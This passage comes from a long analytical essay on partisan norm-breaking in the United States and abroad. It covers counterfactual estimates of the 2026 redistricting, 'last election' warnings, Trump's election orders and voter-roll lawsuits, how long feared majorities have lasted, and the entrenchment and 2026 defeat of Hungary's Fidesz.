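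2. Find the median swing across the state, so that one unusually strong or weak candidate does not distort the figure. In North Carolina it was about 17.4 points towards the Democrats.
3. Apply the median swing to Trump's 2024 margin in each district of the old map. With a swing of 17.4 points, a district that Trump carried by 15 goes to the Democrats by 2.4, and one he carried by 20 stays Republican by 2.6.

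For North Carolina, this gives ten Democrats and four Republicans under the old map, the same result as under the new one when Trende wrote. In Texas, Republicans would still have lost the two seats they lost in November under the old map, and would not have won the 32nd district, so the new map probably gained them one seat. Republicans in California would have fallen from nine seats to five under the commission's map, or perhaps four, so Democratic retaliation there may have added one seat or none.

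Tennessee Republicans lost a seat because of their own map, but their total did not change. To break up Memphis, they cut Trump's margin in the 4th district from 44 points to 24, and the Democrat won there by about 280 votes. That implies a swing of roughly 24 points, so the Republican would have won by about 20 under the old lines. But the old lines would also have kept Memphis Democratic, so Republicans lost one seat and gained one.

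The counts differ largely because they use different baselines. CNN's figure of two out of 15 compares the result with what Republicans were aiming for, while Rakich and the Times compare it with what the same voters would have produced on the old maps. Republicans could therefore have missed nearly all their targets and still done slightly better than they would have on the old maps.

Blake makes the stronger claim that the plan lost Republicans seats, though the counterfactual analyses that dispute this are more convincing. Blake's claim rests partly on Republicans' loss of half a dozen or more seats in North Carolina, but the 2025 redraw there changed only two districts, the 1st and the 3rd. Republicans lost the 3rd, and their other losses came in districts whose boundaries had not changed, so the redraw is very unlikely to have lost them more than one seat. Nichols also found that the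 party's heaviest losses in North Carolina and Ohio came in districts that the mapmakers had barely changed.

However, the method assumes that the swing would have happened anyway, and redistricting may have caused part of it. Trende mentions the argument that *Callais* spurred Black turnout in some states. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who survived in a redrawn district, said that redistricting had angered voters. New lines can also separate incumbents from voters who know them. About three in five voting-age residents were new to the Texas district where Monica De La Cruz, a Republican, lost her seat. If such effects moved votes, the method wrongly applies them to the old map too, which makes the redraws look better for Republicans than they were. The Associated Press attributed the Democratic surge mainly to dissatisfaction with Trump, the economy and the war with Iran, which suggests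 that these effects were fairly small.

A third possible baseline is a neutral map. The Times estimated that if every map had been drawn without regard to party, Democrats might have come close to two-thirds of the House, with nearly 20 more seats in Texas, Florida and Georgia alone. Most of that Republican advantage predates 2025, so it reflects gerrymandering in general more than the mid-decade contest.

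Whether the norm-breaking helped therefore depends on the goal. It did not save the House for Republicans, since Democrats ended at least 39 seats above the 218 they needed, too many for a few seats either way to change control. In a closer year, the higher bar that Axios measured might have been decisive. The maps may also help Republicans later. *Political Control Over Redistricting and the Partisan Balance in Congress* (Coriale, Kolliner and Kaplan, 2025) estimated that Republican control of redistricting over the past two decades raised the party's share of House seats by 8.2 percentage points in the three elections that followed. It found significant effects for Democrats only in large states. Trende expects either 2028 or 2030 to be a poor year for Democrats, in which the new maps should perform as intended.

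### Plans for 2028

Democrats have announced more redraws than Republicans since *Callais*. Maryland's amendment allows a map targeting the state's only Republican seat. New York's legislature passed an amendment in June 2026 that would let it bypass the state's redistricting commission. It must pass the amendment again and then win a referendum in 2027. Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, has said he would sign a new map if legislators sent him one, and Virginia's Democrats could restart the amendment process before the state's 2027 elections. Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, offered to support a redraw if Democrats won supermajorities in both chambers, but they fell three seats short in the state Senate.

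Some Democrats have backed away from redrawing maps. Governor Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey, who had been open to a new map after *Callais*, dropped the idea after the election, citing gerrymanders that had backfired in other states. In Colorado, the state Supreme Court blocked a Democratic proposal in June, but voters then rejected a conservative measure that would have made mid-decade redraws harder, so the question of a redraw there remains open.

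On the Republican side, Governor Tate Reeves expects Mississippi's legislators to redraw districts before the state's 2027 elections, and South Carolina's legislators may try again. Missouri's voters have ruled out using the 2025 map in 2028. Republicans in Kansas had hoped to win the governorship and so avoid a veto, but Democrats kept the office. Indiana's Republican governor, Mike Braun, had pushed for the map that the state senate rejected and had vowed to help Trump unseat the senators who opposed it. But in November he said "you'd have to be an idiot" to think the idea would return in the next session.

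## The American record: election rules and "last election" warnings

The Republicans behind the Texas map feared losing a midterm, as the president's party usually does. Other Americans, on both sides, have warned that the coming election will be the last one that counts. In the repeated game, a party that believes this warning sees almost no chance of a future contest, so it has little reason to hold back now.

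### The argument of "The Flight 93 Election"

The best-known warning from the right is an essay that Anton (2016) published under a pseudonym in the *Claremont Review of Books*, two months before Trump beat Hillary Clinton. The title refers to the passengers who fought the hijackers of United Airlines Flight 93 on 11 September 2001 because they expected to die otherwise. Michael Anton, a conservative writer, argued in steps:

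1. Conservatives say that the decline of virtue, faith and family is ruining the country. If they mean it, they must believe that disaster is coming, and it makes no sense for them to carry on as before.
2. Ordinary conservative politics has not stopped the decline. Republicans have been losing since 1988, they waste the midterms they win, and their only presidential majority in that time was 50.7 per cent in 2004.
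3. The contest is tilted against them. Universities and the media are hostile, and Republican leaders handicap themselves. Most important, immigration makes the electorate more Democratic with every cycle.
4. Democrats therefore think they are close to a permanent victory, after which they need no longer pretend to respect "democratic and constitutional niceties". They are right.
5. A Clinton presidency would bring the whole progressive programme and the persecution of people who resist it.
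6. Trump may fail, but he alone promises to cut immigration. Some chance of survival is better than none.

The last step does not require Trump to be a good candidate, because if defeat means certain death, any alternative with a chance of success is worth trying, however reckless. In the assurance game, this means the loss from being struck is so large that almost no level of trust in the other side would justify restraint. Anton asked readers only to vote, which breaks no norm, but the same reasoning would support nearly any act that kept Clinton out of office.

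The argument therefore depends on the claim that defeat would be permanent, and the support for that claim is weak. Anton was describing a majority of lawful voters, which is closer to a popular majority than an entrenched one, although he thought Democrats were importing those voters on purpose. He also assumed that immigrants and their descendants would keep voting as they had, and doubted that Republicans would ever win much more than 40 per cent of them. Hispanic voters are only a rough proxy for immigrants, but the main surveys after the 2024 election found that more than 40 per cent of them had voted for Trump. Many Hispanic voters moved back towards the Democrats in 2026.

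Anton's own account of the essay gives some reason to think the fear was sincere. In RealClearBooks' *The Flight 93 Election* (2019), he recalls writing it in two days and expecting little notice, partly because he thought that hiding an author's name loses half the readers. Someone who only wanted attention would probably have signed the essay, although Anton did join Trump's National Security Council in January 2017.

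In 2016 Anton called that year's election "the final test", but four years later he published *The Stakes*, subtitled *America at the Point of No Return*. *The Finger in the Dike Election*, in the Claremont Review of Books, says the book again urged Americans to vote for Trump, however disappointed they were with him. Trump lost, but Republicans won back the House in 2022 and the presidency in 2024.

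### "Last election" warnings from 2023 to 2026

Elon Musk, the businessman who became Trump's largest donor, revived the immigration argument in September 2024, writing that if Trump did not win, "this will be the last election". Musk claimed that Democrats would give citizenship to enough illegal immigrants in swing states to make the whole country a one-party state like California. The timetable alone makes this doubtful. Democrats would have had to overcome or abolish the filibuster to pass a legalisation law, and new permanent residents must normally wait five years before applying for citizenship, so the electorate could hardly have changed much before 2030.

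A simpler claim was that noncitizens were already voting. SuperTalk 92.9's *Supreme Court says VA can continue purging voter registrations* said such voting was rare, but that the issue was a main part of the message from Trump and other Republicans that year.

On the eve of the same election, Oprah Winfrey told a rally for Kamala Harris that if people stayed home they might not have the chance "to ever cast a ballot again". Democrats making this argument could point to Trump's attempt to stay in office after losing in 2020. They also cited a July 2024 speech in which he told Christians that after four more years they would not have to vote again. Trump's defenders took this to mean only that he would have solved their problems by then. In August 2025 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois suggested that Trump was sending troops to cities to stop or control the 2026 elections. A month later Governor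 Gavin Newsom of California said, "I fear that we will not have an election in 2028."

The Democrats had better evidence about intentions, because Trump had already tried to overturn an election, but less evidence that he could stop one. The states run American elections, Congress sets the date of federal ones by law, and a president has no power to cancel them. The Democrats' warning was also easier to check because Trump won, while Musk's prediction depended on a Harris victory and can't be conclusively disproved.

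Mark Tushnet, who coined the term "constitutional hardball", has made a similar argument. In a 2023 letter, he and the political scientist Aaron Belkin urged President Biden to follow his own reading of the Constitution whenever the Court's "MAGA justices" got it gravely wrong. They accepted that later Republican presidents would cite the precedent, but replied that such presidents "might well ignore federal courts regardless". Law & Liberty's *Mark Tushnet's Flight 93 Moment* (2023) compared this with Anton's essay. It objected that Republican presidents had put up with decades of unwelcome rulings, and that people who keep predicting an enemy's seizure of power help to bring it about. The comparison is fair to the letter's argument about future Republican presidents, which is purely preemptive, but Tushnet and Belkin also based their case on rulings the Court had already made. Biden did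 not take the advice.

### The effort to overturn the 2020 result

Trump spent much of 2020 predicting that mail ballots would corrupt the election, and after losing to Biden he said they had. On 6 January 2021 he told a crowd in Washington that unless they fought "like hell" they would not have a country any more. By then he and his allies had filed more than 60 lawsuits and lost nearly all of them, some before judges he had appointed. He had pressed Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" enough votes to reverse the result there, and supporters in seven states had signed certificates naming themselves presidential electors. He still hoped Vice President Mike Pence, who presided over the count in Congress, would refuse to count some states' votes. Pence declined, and part of the crowd stormed the Capitol.

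The lawyer John Eastman had written a legal justification for the plan involving Pence, which made it look like hardball. The false certificates and the attack went well beyond hardball. In 2022 a federal judge in California, David Carter, called the plan "a coup in search of a legal theory". Later that year members of both parties in Congress passed a law stating that the vice president has no power to reject electoral votes and raising the number of members needed to object to a state's result. It is one of the few recent American cases in which the parties answered a breach with a neutral rule.

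Prosecutors dropped the federal case against Trump after he won in 2024, and on his first day back in office he pardoned most of the people convicted over the attack. As of April 2026 he had still not accepted his 2020 loss, according to Gulf Daily News' *Trump revives poll fraud claims after Virginia redistricting loss*.

### Two executive orders

Trump's second administration has acted on the same stated fear, that noncitizens and mail ballots corrupt elections. In March 2025 Trump signed an order that sought to require documentary proof of citizenship on the national voter registration form and threatened to withhold money from states that count mail ballots arriving after Election Day. Federal judges in Washington, D.C., and Massachusetts blocked its main provisions, ruling that the Constitution gives the states and Congress power over election rules. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held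 in a separate case that states may count late-arriving ballots, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court clears the way for Trump mail voting order*.

A March 2026 order went further, telling the Department of Homeland Security to compile lists of citizens in each state and the Postal Service to deliver mail ballots only to people on a federal list (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges*). In defense of the order, Jason Snead of the Honest Elections Project, a conservative group, told Lucas (2026, *Will Supreme Court Ruling Make It Harder for Noncitizens to Vote?*) that the government did not want to be complicit in fraud by sending ballots to noncitizens.

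Democratic state attorneys general sued over the order. Axios' *Supreme Court upholds Trump's order to overhaul mail-in ballots* (2026) reports that Judge Indira Talwani blocked key parts of it in June and that an appeals court agreed with her in July. On 24 August the Supreme Court lifted the injunction without deciding whether the order was lawful, despite the article's headline. The majority reasoned that a president's instructions to his own officials had not yet harmed the states, and added that "time will tell" whether what those officials did next was legal.

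Talwani had meanwhile issued a separate nationwide injunction in a case brought by the League of Women Voters. The Supreme Court left this injunction in place on 14 September because the government was unlikely to succeed, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court blocks efforts to stop mail voting this fall* (2026). The Postal Service's restrictions therefore did not apply in November.

By then the Postal Service had moved far from the order's stated purpose. Its final rule would have required election officials to put barcodes on ballot envelopes and upload voters' names and addresses to a federal portal, but WHYY (2026) reports that the Service said it would not verify anyone's citizenship. The rule could have delayed batches of ballots over clerical errors, and it is hard to see how it would have stopped a noncitizen from voting.

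### Voter rolls and proof of citizenship

Since September 2025 the Justice Department has sued 30 states and the District of Columbia for their unredacted voter rolls, which contain confidential information. States have historically managed these rolls. By mid-October 2026, according to ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026), judges had issued final rulings in 26 of the cases and thrown out the great majority. Republican presidents appointed 12 of the 26 judges.

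The department changed its argument as it filed more suits. In the first seven, it cited the 2025 executive order and claimed that it needed the rolls to check whether states were obeying federal election laws. In the next 19, it dropped the order and relied on a part of the Civil Rights Act of 1960 that Congress had written to help investigators prove that Southern officials were keeping Black citizens from voting. Judge Lance Walker of Maine, a Trump appointee, called the government's advocacy "halfhearted". Several other judges concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Carter, who had earlier ruled on Eastman's plan, wrote of the department's "obfuscation of its true motives".

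The administration also expanded Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a Homeland Security database separate from the SAVE America Act, so that states could check their voter rolls against it. In June Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled the new version illegal, finding that the agencies "knew that the database violates those statutory protections" (Euronews, 2026). On 25 September the Supreme Court allowed states to use it while the case continues. The effect on the midterms was probably small, because most states may not purge their rolls systematically within 90 days of an election, as PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026) notes. That autumn the government lost a case over a related plan, described in CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls* (2026), to check state rolls against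 immigration databases and press states to remove the people it flagged.

The searches allow a rough check on the fear. In 2025 Texas ran more than 18 million registrations through SAVE and found 2,724 possible noncitizens, about 0.015 per cent. Officials in Travis County, which includes Austin, investigated 97 of the flagged voters and found that at least 10 per cent, and probably up to 21 per cent, were citizens. Some noncitizens are probably registered, but far too few to decide anything except an extremely close race.

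Proof-of-citizenship bills are meant to solve the same problem. The House passed one in 2024 and another in 2025, and the SAVE America Act followed. The Senate's Democratic majority never brought the first to a vote, and the filibuster has stopped the later ones. A Kansas law of this kind blocked about 31,000 applicants before federal courts struck it down. The appeals court noted in 2020 that at most 39 noncitizens had gotten onto the state's rolls in 19 years. Democrats are about to control both chambers, so Congress will not pass a federal version before 2029.

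### What Trump's opponents did

The boldest response to the fear of a second Trump presidency came before the 2024 election. The Fourteenth Amendment bars from office anyone who swore to support the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection. In December 2023 Colorado's Supreme Court ruled that this disqualified Trump, in a case that a liberal watchdog group had brought for six Republican and unaffiliated voters. Maine's Democratic secretary of state, Shenna Bellows, then reached the same decision. Serious scholars defended the legal argument, but no state had used the clause against a presidential candidate before, and the move would have taken the choice away from voters. The move fits Tushnet's definition of hardball well. Missouri's Republican secretary of state threatened to retaliate by removing Biden from the ballot. In March 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously held that states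 cannot enforce the clause against candidates for federal office.

Since 2025, Democratic officials have mostly gone to court or refused to hand over data. Bomboy counts 23 states that supported the injunction against the 2026 order and 12 that asked the Supreme Court to lift it. These lawsuits are not hardball, because they leave the decision to judges whom the other party may have appointed. Democrats did break norms when they drew new district maps.

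### What became of the fears about 2026

The administration gave election officials reason to worry about the midterms. It planned to send about 1,000 monitors, according to *With nothing but losses* (Rivas, 2026), an article in the Democratic-aligned outlet Democracy Docket. It also repeatedly warned election workers that they could face prosecution. But the federal intervention many officials had prepared for never came, and by the end of election night no major national or statewide Republican had disputed the results, Huseman (2026) reports in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump's midterm threats never fully materialized*. *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (Wang and Parks, 2026) also reports no major disruption.

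Trump's party lost both chambers. That night he said he was "absolutely willing to accept those results", according to The New York Times' *Trump says he will accept results of US midterm elections* (2026). He also said the Democrats "did a good job" and blamed Republican candidates, according to PBS News' *Trump says Democrats 'did a good job'* (2026).

Six weeks earlier, Trump had warned that he would be the last Republican president. AsiaOne's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* (2026) reports that he now said he would "probably" get along with the Democrats and pointed out that he had the veto. Vice President JD Vance, who blamed the war with Iran for the defeat, wrote of losing the Senate "for the next 6 years". Even that forecast assumes that Republicans will be competing for the Senate when the six years are up.

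Democrats who had warned of interference did not conclude that they had been wrong. Rivas (2026), in *‘Celebrate the accomplishment’*, called the normal Election Day a victory that had taken a fight, and the Center for American Progress' *The Midterm Election Strengthened Democracy* (2026) credited voters with overcoming attempts at subversion. These explanations are hard to refute, because an election would be quiet after either a false alarm or a successful defence. The courts clearly stopped the Postal Service's rule, which officials had finalised and were trying to apply, but nobody has shown that lawsuits or preparations stopped troops from going to polling places, since no order to send them is known.

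Huseman found that election officials did not know whether their preparations had deterred anyone, and that the decisive margins had left little room for a challenge. The midterms disproved the prediction that there would be no more elections, but they were a weak test of what he would do after a narrow defeat. Newsom's fear was about the 2028 election, which has not happened yet.

### Telling fear from pretext

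Three kinds of evidence help to distinguish a sincere fear from one voiced for political advantage. Sincere people can be expected to keep voicing the fear when it no longer serves them, to say much the same in private, and to welcome a safeguard that removes the danger without helping their own side. None of these is conclusive alone. For example, people can be inconsistent without lying, and a party may reject a fair-looking rule because it distrusts whoever would run it.

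Parks (2026) notes in *Democrats won big in the midterms* that Trump has claimed widespread fraud for ten years. He makes these claims after results he dislikes, though not after all of them. In April 2026 he called Virginia's redistricting vote "rigged" and blamed mail ballots, but in November he accepted a much larger defeat, even though millions had voted by mail under rules he had tried and failed to change. He may have thought the margins were too wide for fraud to explain, or he may have cared less because he was not on the ballot.

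The private evidence on whether Trump believed his claims about 2020 is mixed. On the recorded call with Raffensperger, he insisted at length that he had won Georgia easily, which suggests that he believed it. But he asked for 11,780 votes, one more than Biden's margin. Six days earlier, according to a Justice Department official's handwritten notes, he had told the department to "just say" the election was corrupt and leave the rest to him and Republican members of Congress. He more clearly failed the test of neutral safeguards, because he rejected the result even after Georgia counted its roughly five million ballots by hand and confirmed Biden's win. The fear may be partly real, but it has not depended on evidence, and several judges found that it was not the true reason for the voter-roll suits.

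Newsom is a fair comparison because he voiced his fear of a cancelled election while campaigning for Proposition 50. A month later he said he was seriously considering a run for president in 2028. The two statements are compatible if he thought a cancelled election was possible rather than likely, but he made a stronger claim to voters. No private statement of his on the subject has become public.

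Newsom's record on neutral safeguards is mixed. Proposition 50 set aside the independent commission's map, but only for three elections, and its text committed California to supporting independent redistricting commissions in every state. A party that wanted a lasting advantage would not have put an end date on the change. Newsom's worry was therefore probably sincere, though his forecast was probably exaggerated. Texas had already redrawn its map, so he would have had a reason to act even without the worry or the forecast.

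## Outcome data: how long feared majorities have lasted

People can sincerely fear the other party's permanent majority and still be wrong about how long it will last. Commentators have predicted lasting dominance for one American party or the other since at least the 1960s, so many predictions can be checked against later elections. *What Does the Working Class Really Want*, a 2024 essay in The Atlantic, counts at least five "permanent" majorities that came and went within one lifetime. The first followed Lyndon Johnson's 1964 landslide, which seemed to doom the Republicans to irrelevance, but they won the presidency four years later.

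### What Rove, Judis and Teixeira predicted

Karl Rove, President George W. Bush's chief political adviser, is reputed to have planned a "permanent Republican majority", but he seems never to have used the phrase. A few days after Bush's re-election in November 2004, he said on television that "there are no permanent majorities in American politics". He did claim that year that a "rolling realignment", a gradual movement of voters towards the Republicans, was continuing. Some years later he described his aim as "Not permanent - durable", and the Newsday reporter Michael Amon searched a news database and found no direct quotation that contradicted him.

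His admirers went further. In *Realignment, Now More than Ever*, Barnes (2004) expected Republican dominance to last "for years, maybe decades". He quoted Walter Dean Burnham, a leading academic theorist of realignment who was not a Republican, as saying that the Senate seats the party had just gained in the South were "probably never going back". Burnham thought only a party split like the one in 1912, or hardship on the scale of the Great Depression, could return Republicans to the minority. A Carnegie Endowment article (2007) quotes a book that credited the party with "a political edge for the foreseeable future".

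Republicans lost both houses of Congress in 2006, two years before the financial crisis brought the kind of hardship Burnham had in mind. In 2004 they had gained Senate seats in five Southern states. From January 2027 Democrats will hold seats in three of those states, with both in Georgia and one each in North Carolina and South Carolina. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) describes the wins in the Carolinas.

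The journalist John Judis and the political analyst Ruy Teixeira made the opposite forecast in *The Emerging Democratic Majority* (2002). They expected women, professionals and minority voters, many of them in growing metropolitan areas, to produce a new Democratic majority "sometime in this decade". In *Get Ready for a Democratic Era* (2007), they predicted that the party would have an advantage over "the next decade, and perhaps longer", but warned that this did not guarantee victory in presidential elections.

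John Judis and Ruy Teixeira were right about when the majority would arrive, since Democrats took Congress in 2006 and the presidency in 2008, but wrong about how long it would last. In the ten years after their 2007 article, Democrats held the presidency for eight years, the Senate for seven and the House for three. Democrats did have an underlying advantage, winning the popular vote in four of the six presidential elections from 2004 to 2024, but it was too small to keep them in control. Both men later disavowed the thesis of *The Emerging Democratic Majority*, for different reasons. Teixeira said in 2024 that it had depended on a "progressive centrism" that the party abandoned after the start of Barack Obama's second term.

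So these forecasters did not predict a majority that no election could end. The word "permanent" came mostly from other people. Nyhan writes in *Karl Rove* that the theory they relied on, in which American politics moves through long eras of one party's dominance, has also lost its standing in political science. A mistaken forecast can still affect what politicians do. Nyhan quotes the commentator Matthew Yglesias, who thought Rove's belief in a coming realignment had shaped the Bush administration's policy choices.

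### Party control since 2003

The table shows which party has held the presidency and each house of Congress since January 2003, including the Congress elected in November 2026.

| Years | President | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–07 | Republican | Republican | Republican |
| 2007–09 | Republican | Democratic | Democratic |
| 2009–11 | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic |
| 2011–15 | Democratic | Republican | Democratic |
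| 2015–17 | Democratic | Republican | Republican |
| 2017–19 | Republican | Republican | Republican |
| 2019–21 | Republican | Democratic | Republican |
| 2021–23 | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic |
| 2023–25 | Democratic | Republican | Democratic |
| 2025–27 | Republican | Republican | Republican |
| 2027–29 | Republican | Democratic | Democratic |

Americans voted in 12 national elections from 2004 to 2026, and the House, the Senate or the presidency changed hands in ten of them. The House and the Senate each switched parties five times and the presidency four times. One party held all three on five occasions. The first, under George W. Bush, lasted four years, and each of the others ended after the party lost the House at its first midterm. Pew Research Center's *Single-party control in Washington is common* (2021) found only one presidency since 1969, Jimmy Carter's, that began with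 control of both houses and kept them past the midterm. Neither Joe Biden nor Donald Trump has done so since.

Some runs have lasted longer. Democrats held the presidency, the House and the Senate from 1933 to 1947, and they held the House continuously from 1955 to 1995. But Republicans held the White House for 26 of those 40 years, and the Democratic House majority was less solid than it looked. By Judis and Teixeira's count, 70 of the 78 Southern Democrats in the House when Ronald Reagan took office were conservatives who would support his programme.

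The longest-lasting American majorities were entrenched ones in the Southern states. Around 1900, Southern Democrats used poll taxes, literacy tests and similar devices to remove most Black voters and many poor white ones from the rolls. Their party then held almost every state office in the Deep South for more than half a century, until federal law and a change in white voters' loyalties ended its dominance.

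In national politics, a party that feared a popular rival has usually waited two to four years for a share of power, and since 1900 has never waited more than 14. The rival could pass laws and appoint judges for life in the meantime, but the record gives little support to the idea that popularity alone can keep a party out of power permanently.

### Four governments that rewrote the rules

Hungary, Poland, Turkey and Venezuela are better tests of the fear of entrenchment, because in each a party won power in a competitive election and then tried to entrench itself.

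| Country and rulers | In office | Main changes | Could elections remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, Law and Justice (PiS) | 2015–2023 | Constitutional Tribunal, prosecution service, public media | Yes, at the second attempt |
| Hungary, Fidesz | 2010–2026 | Constitution, courts, electoral law, most media | Yes, at the fourth attempt |
| Turkey, Justice and Development Party (AKP) | Since 2002 | Courts, executive presidency, most media | Not so far at national level |
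| Venezuela, Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro | 1999–2026 | Constitution, Supreme Court, term limits | No; officials overrode the 2024 vote |

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz won about 53 per cent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to change the constitution on its own. *Hungary After Orbán*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what the party did next. Fidesz began with the bodies that could have stopped it, changing how judges reached the Constitutional Court, narrowing the court's jurisdiction and taking over the election commission. It amended the constitution 12 times in its first year and then replaced it. Later it redrew districts and introduced "bonus votes", which let a party add its winning district candidates' surplus votes to its national total. Fidesz and its allies came to control about 80 per cent of the media.

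PiS never had two-thirds of the seats. In *Why Does Backsliding Depth Vary?*, Benaidja and Bakchiche (2026) think this explains why it fell sooner. They argue that a government crosses a "constitutional threshold" once it can restructure political competition by itself, and that its changes are then very hard to reverse through ordinary elections. In their account, Hungary crossed it between 2011 and 2013 and Poland never did.

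In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's AKP lost its parliamentary majority in June 2015 and regained it in a repeat election five months later. After a failed military coup in 2016, the government purged the state. Under emergency rule, it narrowly won a referendum that replaced the parliamentary system with a powerful presidency. Opposition candidates still won Istanbul and Ankara in 2019. Erdoğan kept the presidency in 2023 with 52 per cent in a run-off, and in March 2025 the authorities jailed his leading rival, Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul.

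When Venezuela's opposition won two-thirds of the legislature in 2015, a Supreme Court loyal to President Nicolás Maduro took away the legislature's powers. After the presidential election of July 2024, the opposition published tally sheets showing that its candidate had won by about two to one, but the electoral council declared Maduro the winner without releasing detailed results. American forces seized Maduro in January 2026, and his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over.

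### Hungary's election of April 2026

Hungarians voted Fidesz out on 12 April 2026, after it had governed for 16 years. Tisza, led by former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won 53.2 per cent of the list vote to Fidesz's 38.6, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). Tisza took 141 of the 199 seats on a record turnout of 79.6 per cent, according to bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026).

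Fidesz had written electoral rules that rewarded whichever party came first, and in 2026 that was Tisza. If the three parties that entered parliament had shared the seats in proportion to their votes, Tisza would have had about 109, a majority but well short of the 133 needed to amend the constitution. The same 133 seats are needed to change around 60 other laws that govern key state institutions, as Pieńkowski (2026) notes in *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections*. An electoral system built to keep Fidesz in power therefore gave Tisza enough seats to undo what Fidesz had done. Benaidja and Bakchiche's article, published two months after the vote, still called such a supermajority for a successor "extremely unlikely".

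Végh (2026), in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, concludes that governments like Orbán's "can be more vulnerable than they appear". Orbán's defeat is only limited evidence for this. International observers had found "no level playing field", and CSIS lists much that had to go right for Tisza, including a gifted leader, investigative journalism, hard campaigning in the countryside and a bad economy. Hungary also belongs to the European Union, which had frozen much of Hungary's funding, a pressure Turkey and Venezuela did not face. Still, the election shows that a government can spend 16 years entrenching itself and lose, provided officials count the votes honestly and the ruling party accepts the count, as Orbán did.

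Undoing the entrenchment is a separate problem. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, lists Fidesz appointees whose terms run well past the next election in 2030. Only five of the Constitutional Court's 15 judges leave within four years, and its president, a founding member of Fidesz, can stay until 2037. The constitution also contains what Scheppele calls a trap:

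1. Parliament needs the consent of a three-member Fiscal Council to pass a budget. Fidesz appointed all three, and the first term to end runs until 2029.
2. Two of them can block the budget.
3. If parliament has no budget by 31 March, the president can dissolve it and call an election.

The president, Tamás Sulyok, was another Fidesz choice. Magyar's government asked him to resign, and when he refused, parliament passed a constitutional amendment in July to remove him. ABC News' *Hungary's president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term* (2026) reports that he signed it himself. His departure should weaken the trap, and it suggests that a supermajority can do what Donald Tusk's government in Poland could not. But removing him this way was also a kind of hardball, much like Fidesz's use of the new constitution in 2011 to cut short the term of the Supreme Court's president.

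### How often democracies recover

Four countries are too few to give a base rate. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg uses thousands of expert assessments to score the quality of democracy in each country. Its 2025 policy brief, *U-turns*, covers 99 episodes of decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. About 80 per cent ended in breakdown, meaning the country stopped being a democracy by V-Dem's measure. In 46 per cent, the country broke down and then reversed course, on average within five years of the start of the decline. Since 1994, 54 per cent of the countries that broke down have recovered.

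Recovery looks much less likely after a long decline. No democracy that broke down has returned to its earlier level after more than ten years of decline, with the possible exception of Bolivia. Hungary, whose decline began in 2010, would be the first clear case if it did so.

These figures describe governments that had already begun to damage democracy, which most election winners never do. V-Dem counts 64 such episodes from 1994 to 2023, about two a year. If about 90 democracies each hold a national election roughly every four years, that is about one episode per ten elections. The estimate is crude, and the risk is much higher with some parties than with others. The entrenchment that parties fear is uncommon, but it is often severe when it happens.

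Recovery can also be short-lived. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, whose work Scheppele cites, found that about 90 per cent of the countries that had returned to democracy since 1994 failed to keep their regained level of democracy for five years. Parties, then, rarely gain lasting control through popularity but sometimes do through entrenchment, and its effects can outlast the party responsible.

Recoveries look quick in the V-Dem figures, and long declines look more hopeless than they may be, partly because of the definition of a turnaround. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts a turnaround only when democratisation closely follows the decline and is linked to it. A recovery after a long stable autocracy would count as a new transition instead.

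### Did resistance cut these majorities short?

Some of these majorities may have ended early because their opponents fought them early. If so, the record makes patience look safer than it was.

The American record offers limited support for this argument. Both parties have suffered midterm losses while in power, whatever tactics the opposition was using, which suggests ordinary swings in opinion. Hardball probably affected the House in 2012, when Democratic candidates won more votes nationally but Republicans kept the majority, partly because of the maps they had drawn after the 2010 census. The majority that Judis and Teixeira forecast might have lasted somewhat longer without hardball, although Democrats had already lost the House in 2010, under the old maps.

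Abroad, the case for early resistance is stronger. V-Dem finds that successful recoveries usually began within one electoral cycle, four to six years after the decline started. It mainly credits independent courts, election authorities, broad opposition coalitions and mass protest. It also cites Cleary and Öztürk's finding that attempts to remove a government that is eroding democracy were most likely to end in democratic breakdown when they used irregular means. Venezuela fits this pattern. Chávez's opponents backed a coup that removed him for two days in 2002, and their boycott of the 2005 legislative election left his allies with every seat. In Turkey, the failed coup gave Erdoğan the emergency powers under which he changed the constitution.

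This comparison can't prove that irregular methods made things worse, because opponents may resort to coups mainly against the most dangerous governments, which would have been hard to remove anyway. V-Dem's figures also don't separate lawful hardball from ordinary opposition. They support acting early, but they don't show whether breaking a norm adds anything to voting, suing and marching.

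## Experiments on fear: what voters do when they expect the other side to cheat

Historical cases seldom settle whether fear caused a party to break a norm, because frightened parties differ from calm ones in many other ways. Experiments on voters can get closer to an answer. Most of this work is American, and its goal is to explain why people who say they value democracy vote for politicians who damage it.

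### What partisans expect of each other

Braley and colleagues, who proposed the subversion dilemma, first surveyed 1,973 American partisans. They compared people's own willingness to subvert democratic norms with the willingness they expected from the other party's supporters. *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy* (Druckman 2022) reused their questions, which cover seven breaches: banning the other side's rallies, ignoring rulings by its judges, freezing its social media accounts, cutting polling stations in towns that support it, passing laws that help one's own party win, reinterpreting the Constitution to block its policies, and using violence to stop its laws. Some of these are constitutional hardball and others are plainly illegal, so the results concern norm-breaking in general.

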